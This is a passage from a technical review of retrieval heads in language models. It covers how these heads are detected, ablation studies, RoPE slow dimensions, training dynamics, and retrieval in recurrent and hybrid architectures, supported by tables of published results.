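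Lin and colleagues also claim that fixed heads cannot replace the active ones. For each token, they ran the model once, noted which heads copied, discarded the token, and ran the model again with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads, on average, from the top of the fixed ranking. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the active heads reduced accuracy to almost zero at nearly every length and depth, while masking the fixed heads caused failures in only some conditions.

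This comparison favours the active heads. Masking them removes every head that has just copied the token, whereas masking the fixed set removes some heads that are idle at that moment and leaves some active ones in place. Masking the active heads would therefore do more damage even if every head in the pool were equally capable. The two sets also match in size only on average. The number of active heads varies widely around 13, so the procedure masks the most heads when the most are copying.

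The scoring exaggerates the difference further, because one wrong character in the identifier counts as a complete failure. If an identifier is 20 tokens long and the model gets each token right 90% of the time, it reproduces the whole identifier in about 12% of trials. A fairer test would mask equal numbers of active heads from inside and outside the fixed top 20.

In another experiment, the researchers masked up to 20 active heads at each token, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero. About 13 heads are active at a time, so masking 20 usually removes all of them. Other heads, including several from the fixed top 20, began to copy in their place but could not make up for the loss. The result shows that the model needs the active heads as a group, but it does not show that any particular head is irreplaceable.

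Their practical test avoids most of these problems. On questions that require several facts, a small network used the model's internal state to predict which five heads would attend most to the relevant text. Those heads' attention then determined which parts of the input the model could see. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 0.559 with the predicted heads, compared with 0.510 with five fixed heads. Three other models gained less than 0.02 over fixed heads, and Llama 3.2 3B did better with fixed heads (0.539 against 0.499). With ten heads, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.388 using predicted heads and 0.377 using fixed ones, about the same as with ten random heads. Choosing heads anew instead of using a fixed set can help, but the benefit is far smaller than the masking experiment suggests.

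### Transfer between tasks and models

A head's role may also change with the task. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) compared retrieval scores across tasks. Scores on real tasks were mostly similar to scores on their synthetic versions, except when those versions were purely symbolic, such as chained dictionary lookups. But the heads for question answering differed considerably from those for citing the number of a relevant document, and even more from those that attended to the relevant text inside it. The researchers suggest that models have task-specific subsets of retrieval heads.

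Heads that rank highly on one task may still be needed on another, so different scores don't necessarily mean separate mechanisms. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) tested this in Qwen2-VL, a model that can read text in images. Disabling the 20 heads most involved in reading plain text, tables or formulas lowered recall on a separate retrieval task from 0.91 to 0.36, 0.40 and 0.25, respectively. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the effect depended more on how many heads the researchers disabled.

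Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues made a similar comparison with ordinary documents in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026). They built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator, and ranked QRHeads separately for each task in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then disabled the top heads from one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within each model, heads found on one task were generally needed for the others too.

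Heads can't be matched one to one between models, so Anand and colleagues asked whether the tasks whose heads cause the most damage when disabled are the same in different models. They mostly were not, with one model's results explaining only 2 to 15% of the variance in another's. The tasks that suffered most when heads were disabled were more consistent across models, with 18 to 59% of the variance explained. Both ranges are imprecise because there were only eight tasks. The weak agreement in the first comparison may also be partly due to the broad transfer within each model. If disabling the heads from any task harms all the others, the choice of source task makes little difference, and there is little variation to compare.

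The same study used activation patching to check that the heads carry the answer. Restoring their normal outputs recovered much or nearly all of the probability that the correct answer had lost. Restoring the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

### Heads used in counting

A model may need different heads at different steps of a task. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through essays. Letting the models reason first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points across 12 model groups. To find out why, the researchers examined the heads of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on inputs of about 10,000 tokens.

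Without reasoning, a model has to collect information about all the records at the moment it gives the total. The researchers therefore look for heads that spread their attention over many records. If a head puts a total attention mass $M$ on $N$ records, and a share $p_j$ of that mass falls on record $j$, its broad retrieval score is

$$B = \frac{M}{N}\, e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \ln p_j$$

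The term $e^H$ is the effective number of records the head attends to. With four records, a head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over them scores 0.6, and one that puts the same 60% on a single record scores 0.15. When the model reasons, it lists the records one at a time, so the researchers instead use a targeted score, which is the attention mass on the next record just before the model writes it.

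An ablation test compared the damage from disabling the top heads under each score with the damage from disabling random heads in the same layers. For Qwen, the top set contained 128 heads, about 11% of the model's total.

| Effect of disabling heads | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning: change in count, Qwen (32 heads) | 54.5% | 4.0% |
| No reasoning: change in count, Gemma (6 heads) | 24.7% | 6.0% |
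| Reasoning: more failures on the next record, Qwen (128 heads) | 60 points | 10 points |
| Reasoning: more failures on the next record, Gemma (6 heads) | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Reasoning: more wrong totals, Qwen (128 heads) | 100 points | 36.7 points |
| Reasoning: more wrong totals, Gemma (6 heads) | 100 points | 56.7 points |

Random heads also caused many wrong totals, as expected when missing a single record makes the total wrong. The failures on the next record are therefore better evidence that the selected heads perform retrieval.

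Where these heads attend depends on how far the model has got through the task. When Shan and colleagues copied the model's internal state from one list item into the item before it, the model usually skipped a record and continued from there (24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma). Once the list was complete, the model no longer needed the original records. Erasing their representations left the accuracy of the total unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, but erasing those of the list reduced it to 1% and 15%. A detector applied only at the final answer would therefore miss the heads that had found the records.

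### What "retrieval head" can mean

Different detection methods agree with each other less than repeated runs of a single method do, so a model doesn't seem to have one definite list of retrieval heads that every method measures with some error. The lists are not arbitrary, though, because they overlap far more than chance predicts, and disabling the heads on them usually does much more damage than disabling random ones.

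The methods probably disagree partly because they detect heads used at different stages of retrieval. Some heads may locate the relevant passage while the model reads the question, and others may copy the answer into the output as the model writes. QRHead detection favours the first kind, and the copy-based score favours the second. If a model needs both stages, disabling either set of heads can make it fail the same needle test, even though the two sets share few heads.

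The term "retrieval head" is therefore best used to describe a head's role, which is to carry requested information in a particular model, on a particular kind of task and at a particular stage. Claims about retrieval heads should name the detection method, and ablation should confirm the role. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* sets a suitable standard by counting only the damage beyond that caused by disabling the same number of random heads in each layer. If the heads found by copy-based detection are inactive, that doesn't prove the model retrieved nothing, since other heads may have carried the information.

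## How retrieval heads form and which position signals they use

The same detection method finds largely the same retrieval heads in a model and in later versions of it. Wu and colleagues compared base models, which had only general pretraining, with versions built from them. Some of these versions had further training on long inputs, some had training for chat, and one, Mixtral 8x7B, is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward networks but uses only a few of them per token. The heads' retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 within a model family and below 0.1 between families.

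Heads can't be matched one to one between models, so the low correlation between model families is less informative than it looks. Two models could have equivalent retrieval heads in the same layers, and the correlation between them could still be near zero.

Retrieval heads are highly correlated within model families. For example, Llama 2 7B, which has a 4K context window, retrieves with the same heads as the version with an 80K window. The original model therefore already has the heads it would need for a 50,000-token input, even though it can't handle an input that long. Further training must add something else, such as better matches between queries and distant keys.

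### Further training on long inputs

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked retrieval heads in Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, through this extra training. They extended its window from 32K to 64K tokens with 200 billion tokens of further training and raised its RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million. As training went on, the heads that had passed the threshold at the start scored higher, and more heads passed it. The top-ranked heads stayed largely the same in the later part of training.

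Liang and colleagues propose using retrieval heads to monitor such training with little compute. Accuracy on the ordinary needle test is a poor monitor because it levels off too soon. Hunyuan's accuracy was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens and perfect after 50 billion, but the probability the model assigned to the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion.

Their own figures, however, show only a small advantage for the heads. Across three long-context benchmarks, the average correlation with the model's results was 0.79 for the heads' mean retrieval score, 0.74 for the number of heads and 0.75 for plain needle accuracy. A measure based on the probability of the answer had the highest correlation, at 0.82. All these quantities tend to improve over training, so high correlations are easy to get. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that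 the same kind of head measurements captured much of the early learning but missed some later gains in behaviour. A model can evidently keep improving on long inputs after these measurements of its retrieval heads have stopped changing.

### RoPE base and the number of heads

Bayram tested four models to see whether raising the RoPE base to extend the context window leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads. Each trial hid a random five-character passphrase in the text of a book, at lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. A head counted as a retrieval head if, at the answer position, the token it attended to most was in the needle in more than a tenth of trials.

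| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The model with the lowest base has the fewest retrieval heads, so the feared loss doesn't appear. But the paper's claim that the number of heads rises with the base is too strong, because OLMo has more heads than Qwen at half the base. OLMo and Llama 3.1 also differ by 40 heads with the same base, while the two Llama models differ by only five. The models also differ in training data and architecture, which may matter more than the base. A proper test would train the same model several times and change only the base.

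Masking the detected heads lowered accuracy in both models. With all 87 masked, OLMo's accuracy on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen, masking 58 detected heads lowered accuracy only to 0.58, and masking random heads again made no difference.

Qwen's remaining accuracy may come from heads that the detector missed. Bayram also ranked heads by a stricter score, based on attention from the answer's own tokens back to the needle. The Jaccard similarity between the two lists was 0.47 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. If Qwen's two lists are equally long, they share about 36% of their heads.

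### When the heads appear in training

Bayram ran the detector on 45 published checkpoints of OLMo 2, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose roughly 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that the heads are absent at first and form abruptly, late in pretraining.

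The data don't support the first half of that conclusion. The model already had about 100 retrieval heads at the earliest checkpoints, more than the finished model has. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens of training, well before any of these checkpoints, and retrieval heads may form just as early.

The late rise is also hard to interpret. The detector finds only 81 to 95 heads in the released model, less than a third of the number in the late checkpoints, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A later stage of training may have removed most of the heads, or the detector may have behaved differently on the checkpoints. All 45 checkpoints come from one training run, so even a real rise might be specific to that run.

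The content of the training text may affect how much a model relies on its input. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions that followed eight documents, and varied how many came from the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer and worse when tested without documents. Relevant context also shifted training pressure from the feed-forward networks to attention. Attention includes many heads that don't retrieve, so this is only indirect evidence about retrieval heads.

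### Fast and slow rotations

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argue in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that a head can't use RoPE's fast-rotating dimensions to find distant facts, because these dimensions can't consistently raise the attention score at long distances.

The first test of this idea used a single artificial attention head that had to look up values by key. With RoPE, the head learned to give the fast dimensions little weight, and removing them hardly affected its performance. Without RoPE, it didn't learn this weighting.

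They then masked dimensions in three real models, using Liu and colleagues' questions with 20 documents. They chose heads in which more than half of the attention from the question and answer went to the instructions and documents, a looser criterion than copying. The table shows accuracy by the position of the document containing the answer. Each head has 128 dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions masked | 1st (%) | 10th (%) | 20th (%) |
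|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| | fastest 32 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| | slowest 16 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | none | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| | fastest 32 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| | slowest 16 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| | fastest 32 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| | slowest 16 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Masking a quarter of the dimensions made little difference when they were the fast ones, but masking half as many slow ones caused large losses. In Llama and OLMo, these losses almost disappeared when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. Chiang and Yogatama take this as a sign that the slow dimensions matter mainly over long distances. Qwen lost about as much at every position, which doesn't fit that explanation.

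The experiment had no comparison with random dimensions or with other heads, and Bayram added both comparisons. Bayram zeroed either the slowest dimensions or the same number of random ones in OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads. The inputs were 4,096 tokens long, with the needle halfway through.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Accuracy, slowest | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
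| 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. Zeroing the 16 slowest in the retrieval heads barely harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text. In Qwen, the same patch lowered needle accuracy further, to 0.31, but it also made ordinary predictions noticeably worse, so the slow dimensions in that model affect more than retrieval.

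Chiang and Yogatama had used the size of a dimension's query weights as a rough guide to its importance. This guide failed in OLMo, where zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest weights left accuracy at 1.00. Retrieval heads have larger weights than other heads in OLMo and smaller weights in Qwen, with no significant difference in the Llama models.

Bayram extended the test to five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by zeroing the slowest eighth of the dimensions in half of each model's detected heads. Accuracy fell in all five, to between 0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.88 in OLMo. The size of the drop depended heavily on how many heads were changed. In Qwen2.5 14B, zeroing these dimensions in 30% of the heads lowered accuracy by 0.05, and doing so in all of them lowered it by 0.98, so a test on a few heads can easily miss the effect.

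Mistral 7B gave the least clear result. In one run, patching the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only 0.14, while patching the comparison heads lowered it to zero. In another run at the same coverage, accuracy with the comparison heads patched was 0.59. When Bayram chose the retrieval heads by the stricter copying score instead, patching them reduced accuracy to zero and patching the comparison heads had no effect. The first detector probably picked many of the wrong heads in Mistral.

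These results come from a single independent researcher, and nobody has replicated them. All of them use one synthetic needle task, many rest on one random seed, and the longest input in a patching experiment was 8,192 tokens. The loss in Qwen was slightly larger at that length than at 4,096 tokens. How these dimensions behave at 100,000 tokens is unknown.

### Position or content

Bayram interprets the slow dimensions as encoding long-range position, but their rotation speeds suggest a different reading. OLMo's slowest 32 dimensions form 16 pairs, and with a base of 500,000 the fastest of these pairs turns by about 0.00005 radians per token. Over the roughly 2,000 tokens between the needle and the question, it turns about 0.11 radians, or 6 degrees. If a query and key match perfectly at distance zero, this rotation reduces the pair's contribution to the score by less than 1%.

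At these lengths, the slow pairs carry almost no information about how far away a token is. They help retrieval, probably by letting a head recognise the right content at any distance, which agrees with Barbero and colleagues' suspicion that the slowest pairs carry meaning. This also suggests why a higher base is compatible with retrieval, since a higher base keeps more pairs usable over a given distance.

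### Distances that rarely occur in training

Even a head with usable dimensions has to learn to match keys at long distances, and training may offer few chances to do so. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, count how often each distance between two tokens occurs. If $|s|$ is the length of a training text $s$, distance $i$ occurs

$$f(i) = \sum_{s} \max(|s| - i,\ 0)$$

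times. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens, but only one pair at a distance of 2,047. Even if every text filled the window, only a quarter of all pairs would be at least half a window apart, and about 6% at least three-quarters of a window apart. Real texts are often shorter. In SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, the shares are below 20% and below 5% for a 2,048-token window.

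To test whether this matters, the researchers trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on SlimPajama, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. They defined effective length as the longest input at which a model could find at least two of four needles. The 4K model reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. When each model reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. Effective length seems to follow the number of times a distance has occurred, regardless of window size, although two small models are limited evidence for a general rule.

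Their second test changes no weights. A method called STRING replaces the rare long distances with shorter, common ones when the model runs. In an input of nine tokens, the last token's distances to all the tokens, from first to last, are normally

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

STRING drops 8, 7 and 6 and moves the remaining numbers three places to the left, which gives

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.

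It then adds a small constant to the first six numbers so that the nearest tokens still appear nearest. In the main tests, An and colleagues shifted distances by a third of the window, so a token 128K away appeared about 85K away.

On RULER at 128K tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66.6% to 81.7% and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7% to 84.6%. The largest gain was on ∞BENCH's key-value task, where Llama 3.1 70B went from 2.2% to 76.1%. Since the weights did not change, the model must already have had heads that could find and copy most of these values.

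It is less certain that the rarity of long distances caused the failures. An and colleagues also tested three earlier methods, ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA, configured to treat only two-thirds of the window as trained. These methods also avoid the longest distances, but they slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score, from 77.0% to between 74.4% and 76.8%, while STRING raised it to 80.0%. Avoiding rare distances is therefore not enough, and how a method reassigns them must matter too.

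Later work has done little to settle this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the idea mathematically, arguing that distances with a tiny probability contribute almost nothing to weight updates. The measurements by Liang and colleagues fit this explanation only in part. If rarity were the whole explanation, facts at the start of the input would be hardest to retrieve, because they are farthest from the question. Most failures in the 13 open models that An and colleagues examined did fall in the first third of the input. In Hunyuan, however, the correct answer was least probable when the needle was 30% to 80% of the way through, so something must have helped the model retrieve facts at the very start despite their distance.

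### Wider heads

Developers also choose the number of dimensions in each head before training. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (October 2026) trained models from scratch that differed only in whether they divided their attention parameters into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. Three-quarters of the attention layers attended only to the last 512 tokens, so long-distance retrieval depended on the remaining quarter, which used full attention. The team trained the models on 100 billion tokens in 4K-token inputs, then on 8 billion tokens in 256K-token inputs.

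The table gives average RULER scores from 4K to 256K after both stages. The first three columns of results are for models with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Dimensions per head | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads, before and after 256K training | RULER, 0.6B (%) | RULER, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.0, 7.0 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3, 8.3 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
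| 512 | 24 | 5.0, 6.3 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

The widest heads gave the best average at both sizes, and scores on short tasks without retrieval hardly changed. But individual runs varied a lot. The three small models with 128-dimensional heads scored 25.5, 28.2 and 40.1, and the best of them beat the worst model with 512-dimensional heads, which scored 35.6. At 3 billion parameters, each width had only one run.

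The number of retrieval heads was similar at every head width, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the attention parameters in models with wider heads. Nearly all the heads detected before the 256K training were still retrieval heads afterwards. Wu and colleagues found the same persistence, but here the models' whole training history is known.

A short-context model can have retrieval heads and still fail at long contexts. Before the 256K training, the small models with 128-dimensional heads averaged 18.9% on RULER. Multiplying their attention scores by a factor that grows with position, to about 1.5 at 256K tokens, raised this to 29.1% without further training. The factor sharpens attention, so the gain is consistent with the heads spreading their attention over too many other tokens.

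Tokui and colleagues then repeated the 256K training with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen in every attention layer. At each width, the models still improved 82% to 90% as much as they had with everything trainable. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other parts, such as the feed-forward networks and the token embeddings, which change what the heads receive and how later layers use their output.

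Width seems to help most in finding the evidence. Among small models with equal numbers of heads, those with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values scored 37.8%, while those with 128-dimensional queries and keys and 512-dimensional values scored 31.3%.

The benefit may also come from position encoding. In the full-attention layers, RoPE rotates only 64 dimensions of each head, whatever its width, and even the slowest pair completes a turn about every 540 tokens. These heads therefore lack slowly rotating pairs that could match content at any distance, and probably use the unrotated dimensions for this instead. Unrotated dimensions make up half of a 128-dimensional head and seven-eighths of a 512-dimensional one. To test whether width itself improves retrieval, researchers would have to keep that share constant as they widen the heads.

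## Models built with few or no retrieval heads

Masking retrieval heads in a trained transformer only approximates a model that never had them. Some models are built with few or no attention heads, so their errors show more directly what happens when retrieval heads are missing.

### The limits of a fixed-size state

A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so this store, the KV cache, grows with the input. A recurrent model instead keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates with each new token. Linear-attention models and state-space models such as Mamba work this way. After such a model has read a document, the document can affect the answer only through the state.

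Counting shows that such a model can't copy arbitrarily long strings. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible settings, while a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ strings of length $n$. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it continues both in the same way, so it copies at most one of them correctly. Therefore

$$\text{share of strings copied correctly} \le \frac{2^b}{V^n}$$

A state of three bits, for example, has eight settings. For strings of zeros and ones, this gives:

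| String length | Possible strings | Most that the model can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.8% |

The same limit applies to looking up a value in a list when the question comes after the list, because the state has to hold every value until then. If the question comes first, the state has to hold only one key and then its value, however long the list is.

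Real models fail long before they reach this limit. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) replaced all 512 attention heads of Llama 3.2 1B with recurrent ones. Each recurrent head has a state of 64 by 64 numbers, so together they hold 2.1 million numbers, or about 34 million bits at 16 bits per number. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the combined state has room for about 2 million tokens. Yet the model scored only 13.2% at looking up values in a dictionary in its prompt.

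A more immediate problem is that items in the state interfere with each other. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, describe a simple linear-attention layer. With a constant decay factor $\lambda$, its state $S$ and output $o$ are

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{j \le t} \lambda^{t-j}\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

Each value comes back in proportion to how well its key matches the query. Matches of 12 and 6 produce only a twofold difference in weight here, compared with a twentyfold difference in the three-token example of softmax attention. Keys at right angles to each other would not interfere, but at most 64 keys with 64 entries can all be at right angles. The decay also weakens old items. With $\lambda = 0.999$, an item keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. In Mamba and other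 newer designs, what the state keeps depends on the text, which eases these problems but doesn't enlarge the state.

### Copying and lookup without attention

Early comparisons found that these models were weaker than transformers at exact copying and lookup. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) summarises two of these studies. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found, in theory and in experiments, that state-space models struggle to copy precisely. Arora and colleagues (2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, another attention-free design, and traced most of the difference in performance to associative recall, the ability to return the value that belongs to a given key.

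Hsieh and colleagues found that Mamba and RWKV scored lower than Llama 2 7B on short inputs in the RULER benchmark, and that their accuracy fell a lot more between 4K and 8K tokens. These results are weak evidence about architecture alone, because the Mamba model had only 2.8 billion parameters and the models were trained differently. Llama 2 also did badly beyond 4K, the length of its context window, although it has attention heads in every layer.

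The 2026 experiment with Llama 3.2 1B is a better-matched comparison, because every model in it learned from the same transformer. Bick, Xing and Gu disabled that transformer's heads one at a time, ranked them by how much accuracy on dictionary lookup fell, and kept only the top ones. They replaced the rest with recurrent heads and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. SWDE, in the table, tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages.

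| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks, relative to original (%) | SWDE (%) | Dictionary lookup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 72.5 | 99.3 |
| 512, with the same training | 103.0 | 75.3 | 99.4 |
| Original model | 100.0 | 78.6 | 99.3 |

The model without attention heads had as much knowledge as the original but could hardly retrieve information from its context. With ten heads, 2% of the total, it regained most of the lost retrieval performance. SWDE provides better evidence of this than the dictionary task, whose scores are partly circular because the researchers also used that task to select the heads. On SWDE, ten heads recovered 43 of the 51 points lost. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave similar results, but the researchers tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

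It also mattered which heads they kept. When they kept all 128 heads in four layers of Llama, SWDE accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 75.6%, depending on the layers. The worst set of layers scored lower than the ten selected heads.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues (2025) examined how gather and aggregate heads work together on MMLU, where the model has to answer with the letter of the right option. A gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the line break of the right option and retrieves its letter. As in the induction mechanism, the earlier head prepares the keys that the later head searches.

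Researchers cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two, a gather head and an aggregate head. This model still scored 66% on MMLU, but disabling either head lowered its score to about 25%, the level of guessing. However, the researchers had already removed the other heads and layers that might have compensated for them. On a task using a dictionary of 20 pairs, the complete model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

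Recurrent models develop the same two steps, but less sharply. Plotting how much each earlier token contributes to a recurrent head's output, as one would plot attention, shows that the aggregate heads pick up the right line break together with its neighbours. Bick and colleagues think recurrent models compensate by spreading the work over more heads. To test this, they disabled the 30 most important heads in Llama 3.1 8B and in Llamba-8B, a recurrent model distilled from it.

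| Model | MMLU, intact (%) | MMLU, 30 heads disabled (%) | SWDE, intact (%) | SWDE, 30 heads disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 38.7 | 90.8 | 74.0 |
| Llamba-8B | 60.7 | 58.1 | 20.0 | 18.1 |

The MMLU scores support their interpretation, but the SWDE scores don't, because Llamba could barely do that task even when intact. The difference between the intact model's two scores also fits the limits of a fixed-size state, since a question with four options requires far less storage than a web page full of details.

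Bick and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two architectures comes from just a few heads, but their most direct test accounts for about half of it. They built another version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama, and it scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring a single head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made no difference or lowered the score, so the experiment doesn't show where the other 17 points come from.

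### Jamba and other hybrids

Hybrid models combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers, and retrieval tends to concentrate in the attention layers. Bick and colleagues changed nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B so that, at the end of the prompt, they could not read earlier tokens. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

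A few attention layers can be enough for very long inputs. The Jamba Team at AI21 Labs (2024), in *Jamba-1.5*, describes two hybrids with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The team's RULER results show less decline than those of larger-cache transformers:

| Model | 4K (%) | 32K (%) | 128K (%) | 256K (%) | KV cache at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-Large | 96.7 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 9 GB |
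| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 95.7 | 93.8 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 | – | 80 GB |
| Mistral Large 2 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 23.7 | – | 88 GB |

Both Jamba models have an effective context length of 256K tokens by RULER's fixed threshold of 85.6%, though the smaller one passes by only half a percentage point. Their developer ran these tests.

A model with few attention layers can still have retrieval heads. The larger Jamba has nine attention layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 576, more than half as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers also trained it on a high proportion of long documents and included long examples in fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B uses full attention in every layer but did much worse than Jamba at 128K, so a shortage of attention heads can't explain the Llama model's decline.

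### Removing the attention from a hybrid

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled all attention in three trained hybrid models, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. All three then scored zero on the sandwich needle-in-a-haystack test with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Repeating the text and the question, a technique meant to help recurrent models, made no difference. Without attention, Jamba lost about 7 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and about 42 points on MMLU.

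They conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. The zero scores show that the recurrent layers could not retrieve the needle alone, but these layers were trained alongside attention, so training did little to make them learn retrieval. A model trained without attention may do somewhat better, as the fully recurrent Llama's score of 13.2% suggests.

Other evidence shows that recurrent layers do contribute to retrieval. In a hybrid with 20 attention heads, Bick and colleagues found 5 recurrent heads out of 492 that were crucial for dictionary lookup. Reducing the recurrent state size from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy on this task from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

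Michalak and Abreu report that Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with about 15% of its heads, or five per layer. This figure is uncertain, because elsewhere they report that retrieval starts to decline below 27 heads per layer and drops sharply to zero at six. They kept the heads with the most concentrated attention, which may not be the ones that retrieve.

### Intact attention with the wrong query

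Recurrent layers can be essential to retrieval without storing the document. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families by giving them a dictionary of eight pairs and asking for one value. In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval first appears at one softmax attention layer, which the paper calls the reader. The three recurrent linear-attention layers just before it determine which entry it reads. When the researchers copied those layers' output at the last position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases.

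These layers build the reader's query. The reader selected the right entry in only about half of the prompts when its query was computed without them, but it still selected the right entry every time when the keys were computed without them. The layers' recurrent state carries the requested key, which is small, while the softmax layers store the dictionary itself.

Removing these layers left every softmax head in place but reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the smaller Granite model. Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. Removing only the first linear layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in all the models tested, but this result is harder to interpret because disabling early linear layers can leave a model unable to predict even ordinary text. When Zeng and colleagues zeroed the linear attention in the first three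 layers of Qwen3.5-9B, its perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rose from 10.6 to 1,059.

Further training can also misdirect attention heads. Zhou and colleagues studied HypeNet, a family of hybrids converted from transformers. After fine-tuning on step-by-step maths solutions, HypeNet-9B's accuracy on a single-needle test at 256K tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%, even though it kept its attention layers. In the 5B model, the researchers restored only those layers' query and key matrices from before fine-tuning. Accuracy on a harder needle test at the same length rose from 65.4% to 76.4%, and the model largely kept its gains in reasoning. The fine-tuning must have at least partly changed which tokens the heads attended to.

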